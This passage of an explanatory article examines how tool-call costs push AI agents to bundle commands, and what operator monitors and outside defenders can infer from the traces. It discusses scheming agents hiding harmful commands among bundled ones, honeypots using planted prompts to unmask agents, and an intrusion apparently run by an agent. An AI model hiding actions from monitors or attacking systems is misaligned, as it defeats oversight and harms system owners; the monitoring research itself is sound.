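# How the cost of tool calls shapes what a misbehaving AI agent reveals to monitors

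## What a tool call costs and what a monitor can see

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command shell, a file editor or a web search. Companies give agents tasks that take minutes or hours, often with nobody following each step. Anyone who later checks whether an agent did something it wasn't allowed to do has to rely largely on the record of its tool calls.

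Each tool call costs money and takes time, and an agent that tries to make fewer calls leaves a different trail from one that does not, whether or not either is misbehaving. The clearest example is bundling, which means putting several actions into one tool call. People can reasonably disagree about whether making fewer calls makes misconduct easier or harder to spot, and much of the disagreement depends on what a call costs and who can see which part of it.

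### The agent loop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that use tools and pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". They work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the command and adds the output to the end of the prompt. The model then reads the whole prompt again, and the loop continues until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. A round trip is one full pass, in which the model writes a call, the tool runs and the model reads the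 result. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it hands control back to the user.

The scaffold is the software around the model (Bolin calls it the "harness"). It runs the tool calls, returns the results and sets limits. In Codex, for example, the scaffold gives the model instructions about which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user before running a command.

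Codex sends the full history with every request, and Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. Providers use a prompt cache, which stores the processing of earlier context so that re-reading it takes less computation until the cache expires. The cache helps only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Bolin describes an early bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented a match.

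### Misbehaving agents, scheming agents and AI control

A misbehaving agent takes actions its operator has not authorised, whatever the cause. It may have misread its instructions, obeyed a hostile instruction on a web page, or learned a bad shortcut in training. A scheming agent is a misbehaving agent that deliberately hides its aims from its overseers. An agent that uses a password it found in a file without permission, and reports it, is misbehaving but not scheming. A monitor reading a log of tool calls may be able to tell whether an agent broke a rule but still not know whether it meant to conceal anything.

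AI control is oversight designed to keep an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. (Bengio and colleagues use "control" more broadly, for any ability to steer or halt a system.) People who work on AI control assume that a model might be scheming and ask which checks would still work if it were. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists methods for overseeing AI that resists oversight among the most pressing needs, and calls behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

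### What a task costs in money

Providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. OpenAI sorts tokens into input, cached input and output, multiplies each by its own rate and adds up the results. For a task of N steps, where a step is one reply from the model together with any tool calls in it, the bill is therefore

cost = Σ (c·Cᵢ + a·Aᵢ + o·Oᵢ), summed over steps i = 1 to N.

At step i, the model re-reads Cᵢ cached tokens, reads Aᵢ newly added tokens (such as a tool result) and writes Oᵢ tokens. The prices for these three kinds of tokens are c, a and o, respectively.

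Figures from real work are scarce, because most public records of language-model traffic come from chat or short test problems. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly for the everyday work of the team's own laboratory at the University of Washington. Both products log each session by default. The team gathered the logs from September 2025 to June 2026, converted them to one format and removed private content. The logs contain about 357,000 steps and 433,000 tool calls, roughly three quarters of them shell commands. Each user request led on average to 8.8 steps and 10.8 tool calls. The sample covers only coding, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns reflect their particular projects and habits.

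In the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 cached tokens, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Zhu and colleagues list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 of $0.50 per million cached tokens, $6.25 per million new tokens written to the cache, and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the cached tokens cost about six cents, the new tokens about half a cent, and the output about another half a cent. The total of seven cents matches the paper's median step cost. The mean is higher, at $0.11, because a few steps are very expensive.

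Re-reading context accounted for 59.5% of spending over the whole trace, newly added tokens for 29.2% and output for 11.2%. The 59.5% understates spending on old context, because Zhu and colleagues calculate that only 19% of the "newly added" tokens were really new. Most of the others were earlier context that the provider had to process again, often because the prompt cache had expired while the user was reading or typing. Cache misses began to appear after pauses of five minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed. At Opus prices, a complete miss at the median context costs about $0.74, about twelve times as much as a successful re-read.

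Long tasks also cost more per step than short ones. If each step adds g tokens to a context that starts at C tokens, the model re-reads N·C + g·N(N−1)/2 tokens over N steps, and the second term grows with the square of N. In the trace, steps that increased the context added about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average. Over a hundred steps, that growth alone adds nearly nine million re-read tokens, which cost more than four dollars at $0.50 per million.

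### What a task costs in time

The time a task takes has a similar form:

time = Σ (Fᵢ + Oᵢ/v + Rᵢ + Dᵢ), summed over steps i = 1 to N.

Fᵢ is the wait for the model's first token, and Oᵢ/v is the time the model needs to write Oᵢ tokens at v tokens per second. Rᵢ is the tool's running time, and Dᵢ is any delay while a person or program approves the call.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex takes 3.1 seconds to produce its first token and then writes about 61 tokens a second. A 214-token reply therefore takes 3.5 seconds to write and 6.6 seconds in total, including the initial wait. That is a plausible middle value because it falls between the median (4.9 seconds) and the mean (11.5 seconds) of the time the model took per step across both products.

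Tool running time varies far more. The median step spent a tenth of a second on it and the average step almost 17 seconds, because the 4% of calls that lasted over a minute, such as long builds and test runs, accounted for 85% of all tool time. Bundling saves little time when an agent is waiting on a ten-minute build, but for quick look-ups, nearly all of the elapsed time is the model's own waiting and writing.

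Nobody has measured the approval delay directly in these logs. SyFI, the laboratory behind the trace, has since used a larger collection to publish figures for how long each Codex tool call took beyond the tool's own running time. The median was 0.16 seconds and the 99th percentile was 10.2 seconds. Some of this time goes to starting the shell and scheduling the command, so the figures are an upper limit on the approval delay. They are consistent with most calls running immediately and a few waiting, perhaps for a person to approve them.

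### Ten checks, separately and together

Suppose an agent checks ten harmless things before changing a program, such as whether a file exists, which version of a library is installed, and how much disk space is free. It can make ten tool calls, reading each result before making the next, or it can make one call that runs all ten commands.

If the model makes ten calls, it re-reads the median context ten times, and those 1.19 million cached tokens cost about $0.60 at $0.50 per million. Re-reading it once, for a single call, costs about $0.06. Zhu and colleagues list the $0.50 price for the most common models in the trace, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 costs half as much, and the smaller Claude models cost between $0.10 and $0.30 per million.

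Bundling reduces the rest of the bill less, if at all, because the model still has to write ten commands and read ten results. If the model reads and writes as many new tokens either way, the ten separate calls cost about $0.70 in total and the bundled call costs about $0.17.

Ten separate calls take about 66 seconds of waiting and writing. Bundling them into one call takes about 38 seconds if the model writes the same amount of text, and closer to seven if it writes a single reply of ordinary length. Running the commands adds perhaps one to three seconds either way. If a person has to approve every call, bundling also reduces ten interruptions to one.

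These numbers are rough because the example combines medians, and there may be no actual step that had the median amount of cached, new and written text. It also combines token counts from both products with timings from Codex alone. Those timings are uncertain too. Elsewhere, the same paper gives a mean wait for the first token of 3.4 seconds and a median of 2.3, so the nine waits that bundling avoids could total between 21 and 31 seconds.

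Prices have also fallen since the trace. Anthropic's *Pricing* page now lists cached tokens at $0.20 per million for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so re-reading in the example now costs about $0.24 with ten calls and $0.02 with one. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has cached tokens at $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Re-reading still costs ten times as much with ten calls as with one, but it is a smaller share of the total cost. On Claude Fable 5.2, where output costs $40 per million tokens, the ten calls cost about $0.41 in total and the bundle about $0.20, so bundling now saves half the money instead of three quarters. The financial incentive to bundle is therefore weaker, but cheaper tokens don't shorten the waits.

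### Two observers

Two kinds of observer may watch an agent run its ten checks. An operator's monitor is a person or program working for whoever runs the agent. An outside defender protects a system that the agent touches, such as a company's server or a public website, and sees only the commands and requests that reach that system.

| | Operator's monitor | Outside defender |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Every tool call, with its full text | Only those that reach the defended system |
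| Results | Everything the tools returned to the model | Only what the defended system sent back |
| Timing | When the model wrote each call and when its result came back | When each command or request arrived |
| Tokens | Counts for every step | Nothing |
| Task and permissions | The user's request and the scaffold's limits | Nothing |
| Written reasoning | The full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the product | Nothing |
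| Has to infer | What the agent was aiming at, and whether its written reasoning gives the real grounds for its actions | Whether the actor is a person, a fixed script or an agent, who authorised it, and what else it did elsewhere |

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working out what to do. It is the only item in the table that bears directly on intent, but not every operator can read it. Zhu and colleagues found the reasoning only in encrypted form in the session logs of both Claude Code and Codex. According to Bolin, Codex receives a readable summary along with an encrypted copy that OpenAI's servers can decode. A firm that rents an agent may therefore have to judge it from its calls and a summary, while the company that runs the model could in principle read the full text. Even a well-placed operator can't see everything that happens on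 the provider's side. Zhu and colleagues note that they could only guess how the providers' scheduling and caching produced the delays in their logs.

The outside defender has much less information. The interval between two arriving commands combines the wait for the first token, the writing time, any approval delay and any time the agent spent on other machines. A seven-second pause might come from a model composing its next call or a person typing quickly.

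The ten checks look different to the defender and to the operator's monitor. If they all go to a server that the defender protects, separate calls arrive about seven seconds apart, while a bundle can deliver all ten requests within one to three seconds. Such a pattern, in timing or in commands, is a behavioural signature if it helps distinguish one kind of actor from another. For separate calls, the operator's monitor gets ten log entries, each possibly preceded by some reasoning. For a bundle, it gets one entry containing ten commands, with a single stretch of reasoning before it.

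There are three views on whether these differences help a monitor detect misconduct. The first is that cost pressure exposes misconduct, because an agent saving on round trips bundles commands and acts in bursts, which a human intruder would seldom do. The second is that the traces identify the software but not the misconduct, since an honest agent with the same model, scaffold and prices would bundle commands in the same way. The third is that cost pressure hides misconduct, because a harmful command is harder to spot among many others in one call, with little reasoning to explain it.

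## How costs change the way agents call tools

Operators pay for an agent's tool calls and users wait for them, so the expense and delay can affect what the model writes only if someone turns them into something it responds to. This happens in four ways. Developers train models on rewards that fall as the number of calls, the delay or the length of the output increases. Operators and users tell agents to work efficiently or in parallel. Scaffolds limit the context, the number of steps and the running time. Tool designers decide how much an agent can do in a single call.

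These routes can have opposite effects. For example, a reward for fewer calls encourages an agent to bundle actions, while a short time limit on commands makes it check back repeatedly.

### Rewards that count calls

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, an extra search carries no penalty and might help, so training does not discourage unnecessary searches. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 attempts by two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many steps of searching and reading to answer. In 83% of the attempts, the agent could have dropped at least one call or merged it with its neighbour. Overall, 68% of the calls were removable.

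They then trained the models with a reward that puts a price on calls:

reward = [c + (1 − c)·b·E] × [1 + 0.5·tanh(γ(1 − u))]

u = (S + repeats)/B + (1 − E).

The first bracket rewards completing the task. A correct answer has c = 1 and earns full credit, while a wrong one has c = 0 and earns partial credit for E, the share of the necessary evidence that the agent found. The second bracket rewards making fewer calls. S is the number of calls, with a repeated call counted twice, and B is an estimate, fixed before training, of how many calls the task needs. Tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, so the second bracket can raise or lower the reward by at most half, and γ sets how sharply the reward changes with the number of calls. Because b is less than a third, a failed attempt never scores higher than a successful one, however few calls it made.

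The formula counts calls regardless of how much each one does. Suppose that B is ten, γ is one, and the agent gets everything right. Running the ten checks from the previous section as separate calls earns a reward of 1.00, while running them all in a single call earns about 1.36. This kind of reward therefore encourages agents to bundle work into fewer calls wherever the tools allow it.

Training at the more economical of two settings cut the 9-billion-parameter model's calls from 8.3 per question to 3.4, with no significant change in its success rate of about 40%. The 27-billion-parameter model went from 10.7 calls to 5.2, and its success rate rose from 51% to 57%. Bundling can explain only a minority of the smaller model's reduction, because 58% of the calls it eliminated were repeats of earlier ones. About a fifth of the eliminated calls were necessary, which may be why this model became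 less accurate on four sets of simpler questions, where it had fewer unnecessary calls to cut. Its success rate on one of these sets fell from 76% to 63%.

A penalty on tool calls can also reduce them too much. Ye and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model with an earlier method, OTC-PO, which scores each attempt against the shortest correct one in the current batch, so the standard gets stricter as the model's attempts get shorter. After 300 training steps, the model had almost stopped calling tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt.

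*ASTRA* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that the reward causes the change, because its experiments varied only the reward. Rewarding the share of sub-tasks solved made the number of turns grow until training collapsed. Rewarding sub-tasks solved per call made the number of turns drop sharply, and combining the two rewards kept it stable. In *AdaTIR* (2026), a reward that accounts for the difficulty of mathematics problems cut tool calls by 44% and raised accuracy on a competition test by 6.6 percentage points.

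The effect of a penalty depends on what it measures as well as on its size. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), the penalty is −α·max(0, n − B)/B for n calls and a budget of B, so it applies only to calls beyond the budget. Three simultaneous calls count as three, so running them in parallel does not reduce the penalty. *Parason* (2026) instead penalizes delay in written reasoning, measured by the longest chain of text that the model has to produce in sequence, so a second branch running alongside a longer one adds nothing to the penalty. For tools, *ParaAgent* (2026) trains a model to plan its calls, and a program then runs the independent ones together.

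The CARE-PO experiments used open-weight models of modest size and covered only question answering. They show what such a reward can do, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI uses one. The trend in the number of actions commercial models take is mixed. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 recorded attempts at programming tasks. In one simple scaffold, GPT-5.4 took 24.4 actions per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. Claude Opus fell from 47.2 actions in version 4.6 to 33.2 in version 4.8, then rose to 47.6 in Opus 5. If Anthropic does train for fewer calls, other changes can outweigh the effect of that training.

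### Instructions and effort settings

Simply telling a model to make fewer calls may not work. When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt of their untrained 9-billion-parameter model, it made slightly more calls (8.5 instead of 8.3) and its success rate fell by almost five points. A tag asking for low effort worked better, but it removed only 1.25 calls per question and lowered success by about three points. After training that paired the same tag with a larger penalty for each call, the tag removed 4.84 calls and barely lowered success. The effect of an instruction to be efficient seems to depend on whether training has taught the model what the instruction means in practice.

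Anthropic's *Effort* page describes a setting with five levels, from low to max, that affects every token the model writes, including its tool calls. At lower levels, Claude tends to combine operations into fewer calls and to act without first explaining its plan. Anthropic describes the level as a signal to the model, not a strict budget.

An agent's effort setting has a large effect on how many calls it makes. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, took 31.3 actions per task at low effort and 54.4 at the second-highest level. GPT-5.5 went from 24.2 at medium effort to 43.4 at its higher setting. Much of the extra work was exploration and checking. Opus 4.8 reviewed its changes after the last edit in 13% of attempts at low effort and in 67% at the higher level. An agent that skips this check may therefore just be running at low effort.

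The effort setting can also change without anyone choosing to change it. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. An operator who upgrades from Opus 5 without specifying a level therefore moves from high to medium, and might see fewer, denser calls in the logs for that reason alone.

### Limits on context, steps and running time

A model can read only so much text at once, and a long task can fill that context window with old tool results, so scaffolds shorten the history. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage method. When the history passes one threshold, the scaffold replaces bulky old results with short stubs and stores the originals elsewhere. If the history still exceeds a second, higher threshold, the scaffold has the model summarise the oldest part. The agents could call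 a tool to recover a stored original, but rarely did. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) gave an agent a very small window of about 20,000 tokens. With a scaffold that shortened old results and intervened when the agent got stuck, the agent solved 72 of 169 programming tasks, up from 43.

In the logs from the University of Washington, Zhu and colleagues found that the scaffold compressed the history at least once in 18% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions. They link the difference to Codex's shorter context. Compression changes what the model can reread later but has little effect on the style of its commands. Fan and colleagues found that managing the context let agents work for longer without substantially changing how they behaved.

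The agent can also ask for less output, which shows in its commands. For example, it can print lines 40 to 80 of a file instead of the whole file, or run tests with a "quiet" option that leaves out routine messages. Badertdinov and Golubev tracked both habits across versions of Claude Opus. Opus 4.6 used the line-range command for 7% of its file reads and the quiet option for 23% of its test runs. Opus 5 used them for 58% and nearly 100%. The scaffold stayed the same, so the change came from the models, but the figures don't establish whether Anthropic trained for shorter output or the habits arose some other way.

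A limit on the number of calls stops an agent but does not by itself make it use calls more sparingly. Ye and colleagues stopped every attempt after 20 calls, and the untrained 9-billion-parameter model still hit that limit in 16% of its attempts, nearly always without a correct answer. Training that penalized calls reduced the share to between 1% and 3%.

### Tools that take several actions at once

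Tool design determines which savings are possible. With parallel tool calling, the model writes several calls in one reply, the scaffold runs them at the same time, and the results come back together. *W&D* (2026) attributes the savings to having fewer rounds and to replacing several stretches of reasoning with one. Each call keeps its own entry in the log. This works only if the calls are independent, because the model must write them all before it sees any results. Agents used parallel calling sparingly in the Washington logs, where the median step contained one tool call and the average step 1.2. Zhu and colleagues recommend denser or fused calls to reduce overhead.

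Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* page describes a more radical method, in which the model writes a program that calls the tools. Suppose an agent has to find out which of 20 employees went over budget. If it calls the tool directly, it makes 20 round trips and reads thousands of expense items. Instead, it can write a short Python program that looks up each employee in a loop. The program runs in an isolated container and pauses at each tool call while the operator's software runs the call and returns the result. The model reads only the program's final output, which might be a list of three names.

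Anthropic tested programmatic tool calling on a benchmark in which an agent manages projects with 75 tools. Billed input fell by about 38%, with no change in accuracy. In ordinary customer traffic, the company reports typical savings of 20% to 40% for requests that offer the model 10 to 49 tools. These are a vendor's measurements of its own feature, but Anthropic also reports on the same page that programmatic calling cost about 8% more and left scores unchanged on a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence. If the model has to evaluate each result before choosing the next call, a program can't save the round trip.

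With programmatic calls, the operator's software receives each of the 20 look-ups as a separate request, with a label that links it to the program that made it. The operator's monitor can therefore see each look-up separately, whereas a bundled shell command appears as a single entry. The model writes no reasoning between the look-ups, though, because it isn't running at that point.

The shell makes bundling easy because one line of text can run any number of programs. Fan and colleagues gave four open-weight models either a shell alone or a shell with ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files. Models that were good with the shell did well without the file tools and cost substantially less to run, because they could combine several operations in one call. Models that were weak with the shell did better when they also had the file tools. Removing the file tools also removed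 some automatic error checks, so the experiment compared whole interfaces.

### Shell commands in Claude Code and Codex

*Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) provides the best evidence on bundling in everyday work. The analysis splits each shell command into the separate programs it runs, and covers 158,610 shell calls by Claude in Claude Code and 264,670 by OpenAI's models in Codex.

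| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Shell calls that run several programs | 84.2% | 28.7% |
| Average programs per shell call | 5.62 | 1.53 |

If every call runs at least one program, Claude's compound commands contain about 6.5 programs on average and Codex's about 2.8.

Some of these programs work together as a single action. A command that searches a log for errors and passes the matches to a second program, which prints the first 20, counts as two programs but does one look-up. Claude used *grep*, *head* and *tail* heavily, which search for text or print the beginning or end of a file. The 5.62 figure therefore reflects both bundling and the habit of shortening output, and the analysis doesn't separate them.

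According to Zhu and colleagues, Codex waits about one second by default for a command to finish. If the command is still running, Codex leaves it in the background and returns control to the model, which later polls the command by using a tool called *write_stdin* to check whether it has finished. The timing data in SyFI TraceLab fit this description. They show a large block of Codex calls lasting about one second, while Claude's durations are spread more smoothly.

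The time limit means the model doesn't have to wait for a long command to finish, but polling adds round trips. In the original trace, *write_stdin* accounted for 61,000 of the 253,000 Codex calls with usable timings, or about a quarter. These calls lasted around 18 seconds on average, and many returned only about 40 tokens. Each check still makes the model re-read its context, which typically costs the operator about six cents.

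### How much of the difference comes from the scaffold

This comparison can't establish whether Claude Code makes agents bundle and Codex makes them work in small steps, because the models, the developers and probably the tasks also differed. The Claude Code logs contain only Claude models, and the Codex logs only OpenAI's. According to SyFI TraceLab, the larger collection includes 46 developers who used Claude Code and 26 who used Codex, with 20 using both. The tasks probably differed because a request led to an average of 6.4 tool calls in Claude Code and 11.9 in Codex. Analyzing only the 20 developers who used both would at least keep the developers the same.

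The analysis leaves out calls to built-in tools, so the scaffold affects the results. Claude Code has a built-in tool for reading files, and Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 used built-in tools for about 90% of its reads there. GPT-5.5 never used them for reads in Codex. A simple file read therefore counts as a one-program shell call in Codex but usually isn't counted in Claude Code, which inflates Claude's average number of programs per shell call.

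A rough calculation suggests that built-in tools can't account for most of the gap between Claude and Codex. File reading and searching tools make up 9.3% of all calls in SyFI TraceLab, or about 69,000. If all of those calls were Claude's and each would otherwise have been a shell call running one program, Claude's average would fall from 5.6 programs per shell call to about 4.2, and its share of compound commands from 84% to about 59%. Both figures would still be about twice Codex's or more.

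Codex makes somewhat more parallel calls than Claude Code, but this also closes little of the gap between the two agents. In steps that used tools, Codex averaged 1.41 calls and Claude Code 1.16, which is a small difference compared with the one in programs per call.

Experiments that keep the model fixed show that scaffolds change agents' habits. In a simple shell-based scaffold, only 5.5% of Opus 4.7's reads went through a built-in tool, compared with 90% in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models in three scaffolds and found that each scaffold produced its own pattern of failures with both models. Tokens per solved task varied by a factor of 40.

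How an agent calls tools also depends on its model. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold with different models and solved almost the same share of tasks. Every pair differed reliably on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions or how often the agent ran tests. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* says that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more.

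Codex itself may limit how much its models bundle into each call. In the shared simple scaffold, GPT-5.5 needed 24.2 actions per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 needed 33.2. GPT-5.5 also made 69% of its edits by writing small Python programs, which can change several things in one call. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort and Opus at high, and because an agent can make fewer calls without putting more into each one.

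The scaffold therefore very probably explains part of the gap in the Washington logs, but those logs can't show how much. A proper test would run both companies' models in the same scaffolds on the same tasks and count the programs in each command. Suitable logs may already exist. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 in Codex, and both models in a third scaffold, mini-swe-agent, on 731 programming tasks. They used the runs to find faulty tasks, but the same logs would show whether the models still bundle differently when they share a scaffold.

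### Pressures and their expected traces

Each pressure should leave a recognisable trace in an honest agent's log, as long as the task and the tools leave room for it.

| Pressure | Expected trace | Measured example | Where to expect less of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round trip costs money and time | Bundling: one call runs several commands | 5.62 programs per shell call in Claude Code, though some only filter output | The next action depends on the last result, or the agent has separate tools for simple actions |
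| Context is limited and costs money to re-read | Shortened output: excerpts of files, quiet options, stubs in place of old results | Quiet option in 23% of test runs by Opus 4.6 and nearly 100% by Opus 5 | Short tasks, or work that needs whole files |
| Waiting for calls one after another causes delay | Parallel calls: several independent calls in one reply | 1.41 calls per tool-using step in Codex and 1.16 in Claude Code | Calls that depend on each other, or a shell command that already combines them |
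| The scaffold stops waiting for slow commands | Polling: brief, repeated checks on a running command | About a quarter of timed Codex calls | Quick commands, or a scaffold that waits longer |

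## The view that cost pressure gives agents away

On this view, agents give themselves away, even to an outside defender, by combining two habits that seldom go together: sending commands in batches, and trimming or labelling the results for a reader. A person at a keyboard spends time typing, but can read a result at a glance and leave earlier ones on the screen with no extra effort, so they tend to work one short command at a time. A prepared script can run hundreds of commands in a row, but it usually doesn't interpret their output, so its author has little reason to keep that output short or easy to follow. An agent has a reason to batch its commands and keep their output short and clear, because every round trip and every token it reads adds to its cost.

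Most of the evidence comes from attacks by outsiders. An agent that breaks into a server on a criminal's instructions isn't misbehaving as defined earlier, because its operator wants it to break in. But it faces much the same costs as an agent that breaks in without its operator's permission, and the server's defender sees the same kinds of traces.

### A decoy server that timed its visitors

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, made an early attempt to catch agents by their behaviour. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a decoy server, or honeypot, that imitated a poorly protected machine that accepts remote logins. The researchers put it online in 2024 and ran it on ten internet addresses in several countries for about three months. They gave some of the addresses sensitive-sounding names and listed them in search engines that hackers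 use.

Reworr and Volkov tested visitors in two ways. The first test used instructions addressed to a language model, which they hid in the login message, in the output of common commands and in files. A planted prompt might be a request to type a made-up command or to answer a simple question, such as who the first US president was. A visitor that complies isn't an ordinary script, but it could be a person.

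The second test measured how fast the visitor responded. In trials before the launch, Palisade's own agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents, so speed only distinguishes agents from people, and the planted prompts are needed to distinguish them from other bots. A visitor that quickly obeys a prompt is therefore probably an agent.

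The server recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts, and Reworr and Volkov identified eight possible agents. One obeyed a planted prompt with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its standing instructions in response to a second prompt designed to extract them. Another visitor obeyed a prompt but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. Passing the prompt test is enough for a visitor to be listed as a potential agent on their public dashboard, so the eight may include people.

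Eight detections in 8.13 million attempts is about one in a million, so a test that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would produce about the same count even if no agent had ever visited. Reworr and Volkov did not measure the rate of false alarms or how many agents the test missed. The test would have missed any agent that ignored the prompts. The count is therefore weak evidence either that agents were attacking servers in 2024 or that they were rare. Reworr and Volkov call the results preliminary and note that more sophisticated attackers may choose other targets.

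Both tests are also dated. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had five newer models attack a decoy containing the same type of planted prompt, which asked each agent to name its model. None did so in 30 attacks. The team checked 21 of the attacks for signs that the agent had recognised the prompt as an attempt to manipulate it, and found them in all 21. The agents still sent something to the address in the prompt 27 times, usually a blank or a false name. Even a false answer could help a defender who only wants to know whether a visitor understands language.

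Palisade's 1.7-second threshold has been less reliable, because it would classify both Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and Codex as human. Pasquini and colleagues published part of the log of one Kimi-K3 attack, in which most requests arrived between three and nine seconds apart. Codex took an estimated 3.1 seconds just to produce its first token in the University of Washington's logs.

The speed of a visitor's replies is also weak evidence that it is trying to save tokens. A fast reply shows that the visitor does not need time to read and type, whatever its tokens cost. Evidence that it is saving tokens has to come from how it writes its commands.

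### The intrusion of 10 May 2026

The fullest public argument for identifying an agent from its commands concerns an intrusion that Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded on 10 May 2026. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026), who directs the company's threat research, describes how an attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for running Python notebooks. The attacker used cloud credentials found there to obtain a key to a second server. In 113 seconds, the attacker opened eight short sessions on that server and copied the contents of an internal database. Clark attributes the work after the initial break-in to an agent and calls the intrusion the first of its kind that the team had captured.

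Clark assumes that software sent the commands, and asks whether somebody wrote them beforehand or a model composed them during the attack. Clark bases part of the answer on five signs in how the commands are written. Each could save an agent something but also has an ordinary use.

| Sign | What it could save an agent | Why a person or script might do it |
|---|---|---|
| A line of dashes between the outputs of separate checks | Round trips, because the model can tell several results apart when they arrive together | To make a long printout or log readable |
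| Six database queries in one call | Five round trips | To avoid connecting to the database six times |
| Output capped at 30 or 40 lines | The tokens in the remaining lines, both when they arrive and at every later step | To fit the result on a screen |
| Paging turned off, so that long output doesn't wait for a key press | The delay of a stalled call | A script has nobody to press the key |
| Error messages discarded | Tokens spent on reading about failed attempts | To hide routine complaints about missing or protected files |

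The six queries show the pressure most directly. Clark argues that a person would have typed them one by one at the database's own prompt, and that a script writer who knew the database would have saved them in a file, whereas an agent sends them together to get "all results in one round trip". If each step takes about 6.6 seconds, as in the earlier example of the ten checks, making one call instead of six saves about 33 seconds, a large share of a phase that lasted 113 seconds. The saving in money was probably small, because five re-reads of the median context in the Washington logs would cost about 30 cents, and an agent a few minutes into an attack has probably built up much less context.

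Capping the output saves money in proportion to what it leaves out. If a table has 1,000 rows of 50 tokens each, showing only 40 rows keeps 48,000 tokens out of the context. At the Opus prices in the Washington logs, those tokens would cost about 30 cents to read the first time and 2.4 cents at every later step. Clark gives a related reason for the cap, that it keeps rows the agent can't use out of the context.

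The separators add a few tokens, but they make bundling practical, because a model that receives five results in one block of text needs a marker where each one ends. Clark argues that a person doesn't need separators because the command prompt already appears between results, and that a script doesn't because its author knows which commands it ran.

Besides these signs, three other observations suggest that the attacker was an agent. First, one block of commands opens with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do", which looks like a planning note and has no function in a finished script. Second, the attacker reused values from earlier results, such as a database password found in a file. Third, the attacker asked for database tables by name, including one called "credential", although nothing on the server identified the application that owned the database. The names mostly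 matched those of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but Langflow has no table called "credential". Clark concludes that the attacker was improvising from a general idea of what such databases contain.

### Whether a person or a script could have left the same signs

Nobody outside the attack has confirmed that a model was running it. Clark names neither a model nor a scaffold, and Sysdig had no logs from the attacker's side. Sysdig also sells intrusion-detection tools, and the article ends by recommending that kind of product. That is a reason for caution, but Clark prints several of the commands, so readers can check the argument against them.

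The printed commands don't fit the list as well as Clark suggests. Clark writes that the attacker discarded error messages "on every command", but two of the three printed database queries return error messages along with the results. An agent might keep them to learn why a query failed, but if both keeping and discarding errors count as typical of an agent, neither helps much to identify one. The largest request, for six whole tables, also has no cap on its output. The attacker may have wanted all the data, but saving context can't have been the priority there.

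Clark's argument that the attacker was not human depends heavily on the speed of the commands, but Clark describes that speed inconsistently. Clark first says that the attacker sent one block of commands every ten seconds, then two sentences later describes a "sub-second cadence". The five blocks with printed times are 8 to 22 seconds apart. Another eight sessions started within 113 seconds, an average of one every 16 seconds. An agent could easily compose a command in that time, but a person could also paste a prepared block or edit the previous one.

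Clark adds that the commands came from six internet addresses, which would be awkward for a person typing them. But the attacker was using a relay service that automatically spreads traffic over many addresses, whether a person or an agent sends it. Other timings in the article are also inconsistent. The text gives four minutes between the theft of the cloud credentials and their first use, while the timeline gives about an hour.

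The argument about the "credential" table also has a gap. Eight seconds before asking for that table, the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables. If the table existed, the attacker could have read its name from the list instead of guessing it. Picking a table from the list would still suggest that the attacker was not a fixed script, but a person could have done it.

Clark concedes that any one of the five signs can appear in a well-made human script, and replies that the combination is what counts. All five appeared within 113 seconds, in an improvised attack on an unfamiliar database. The reply has force, and its strength depends on a simple rule of probability:

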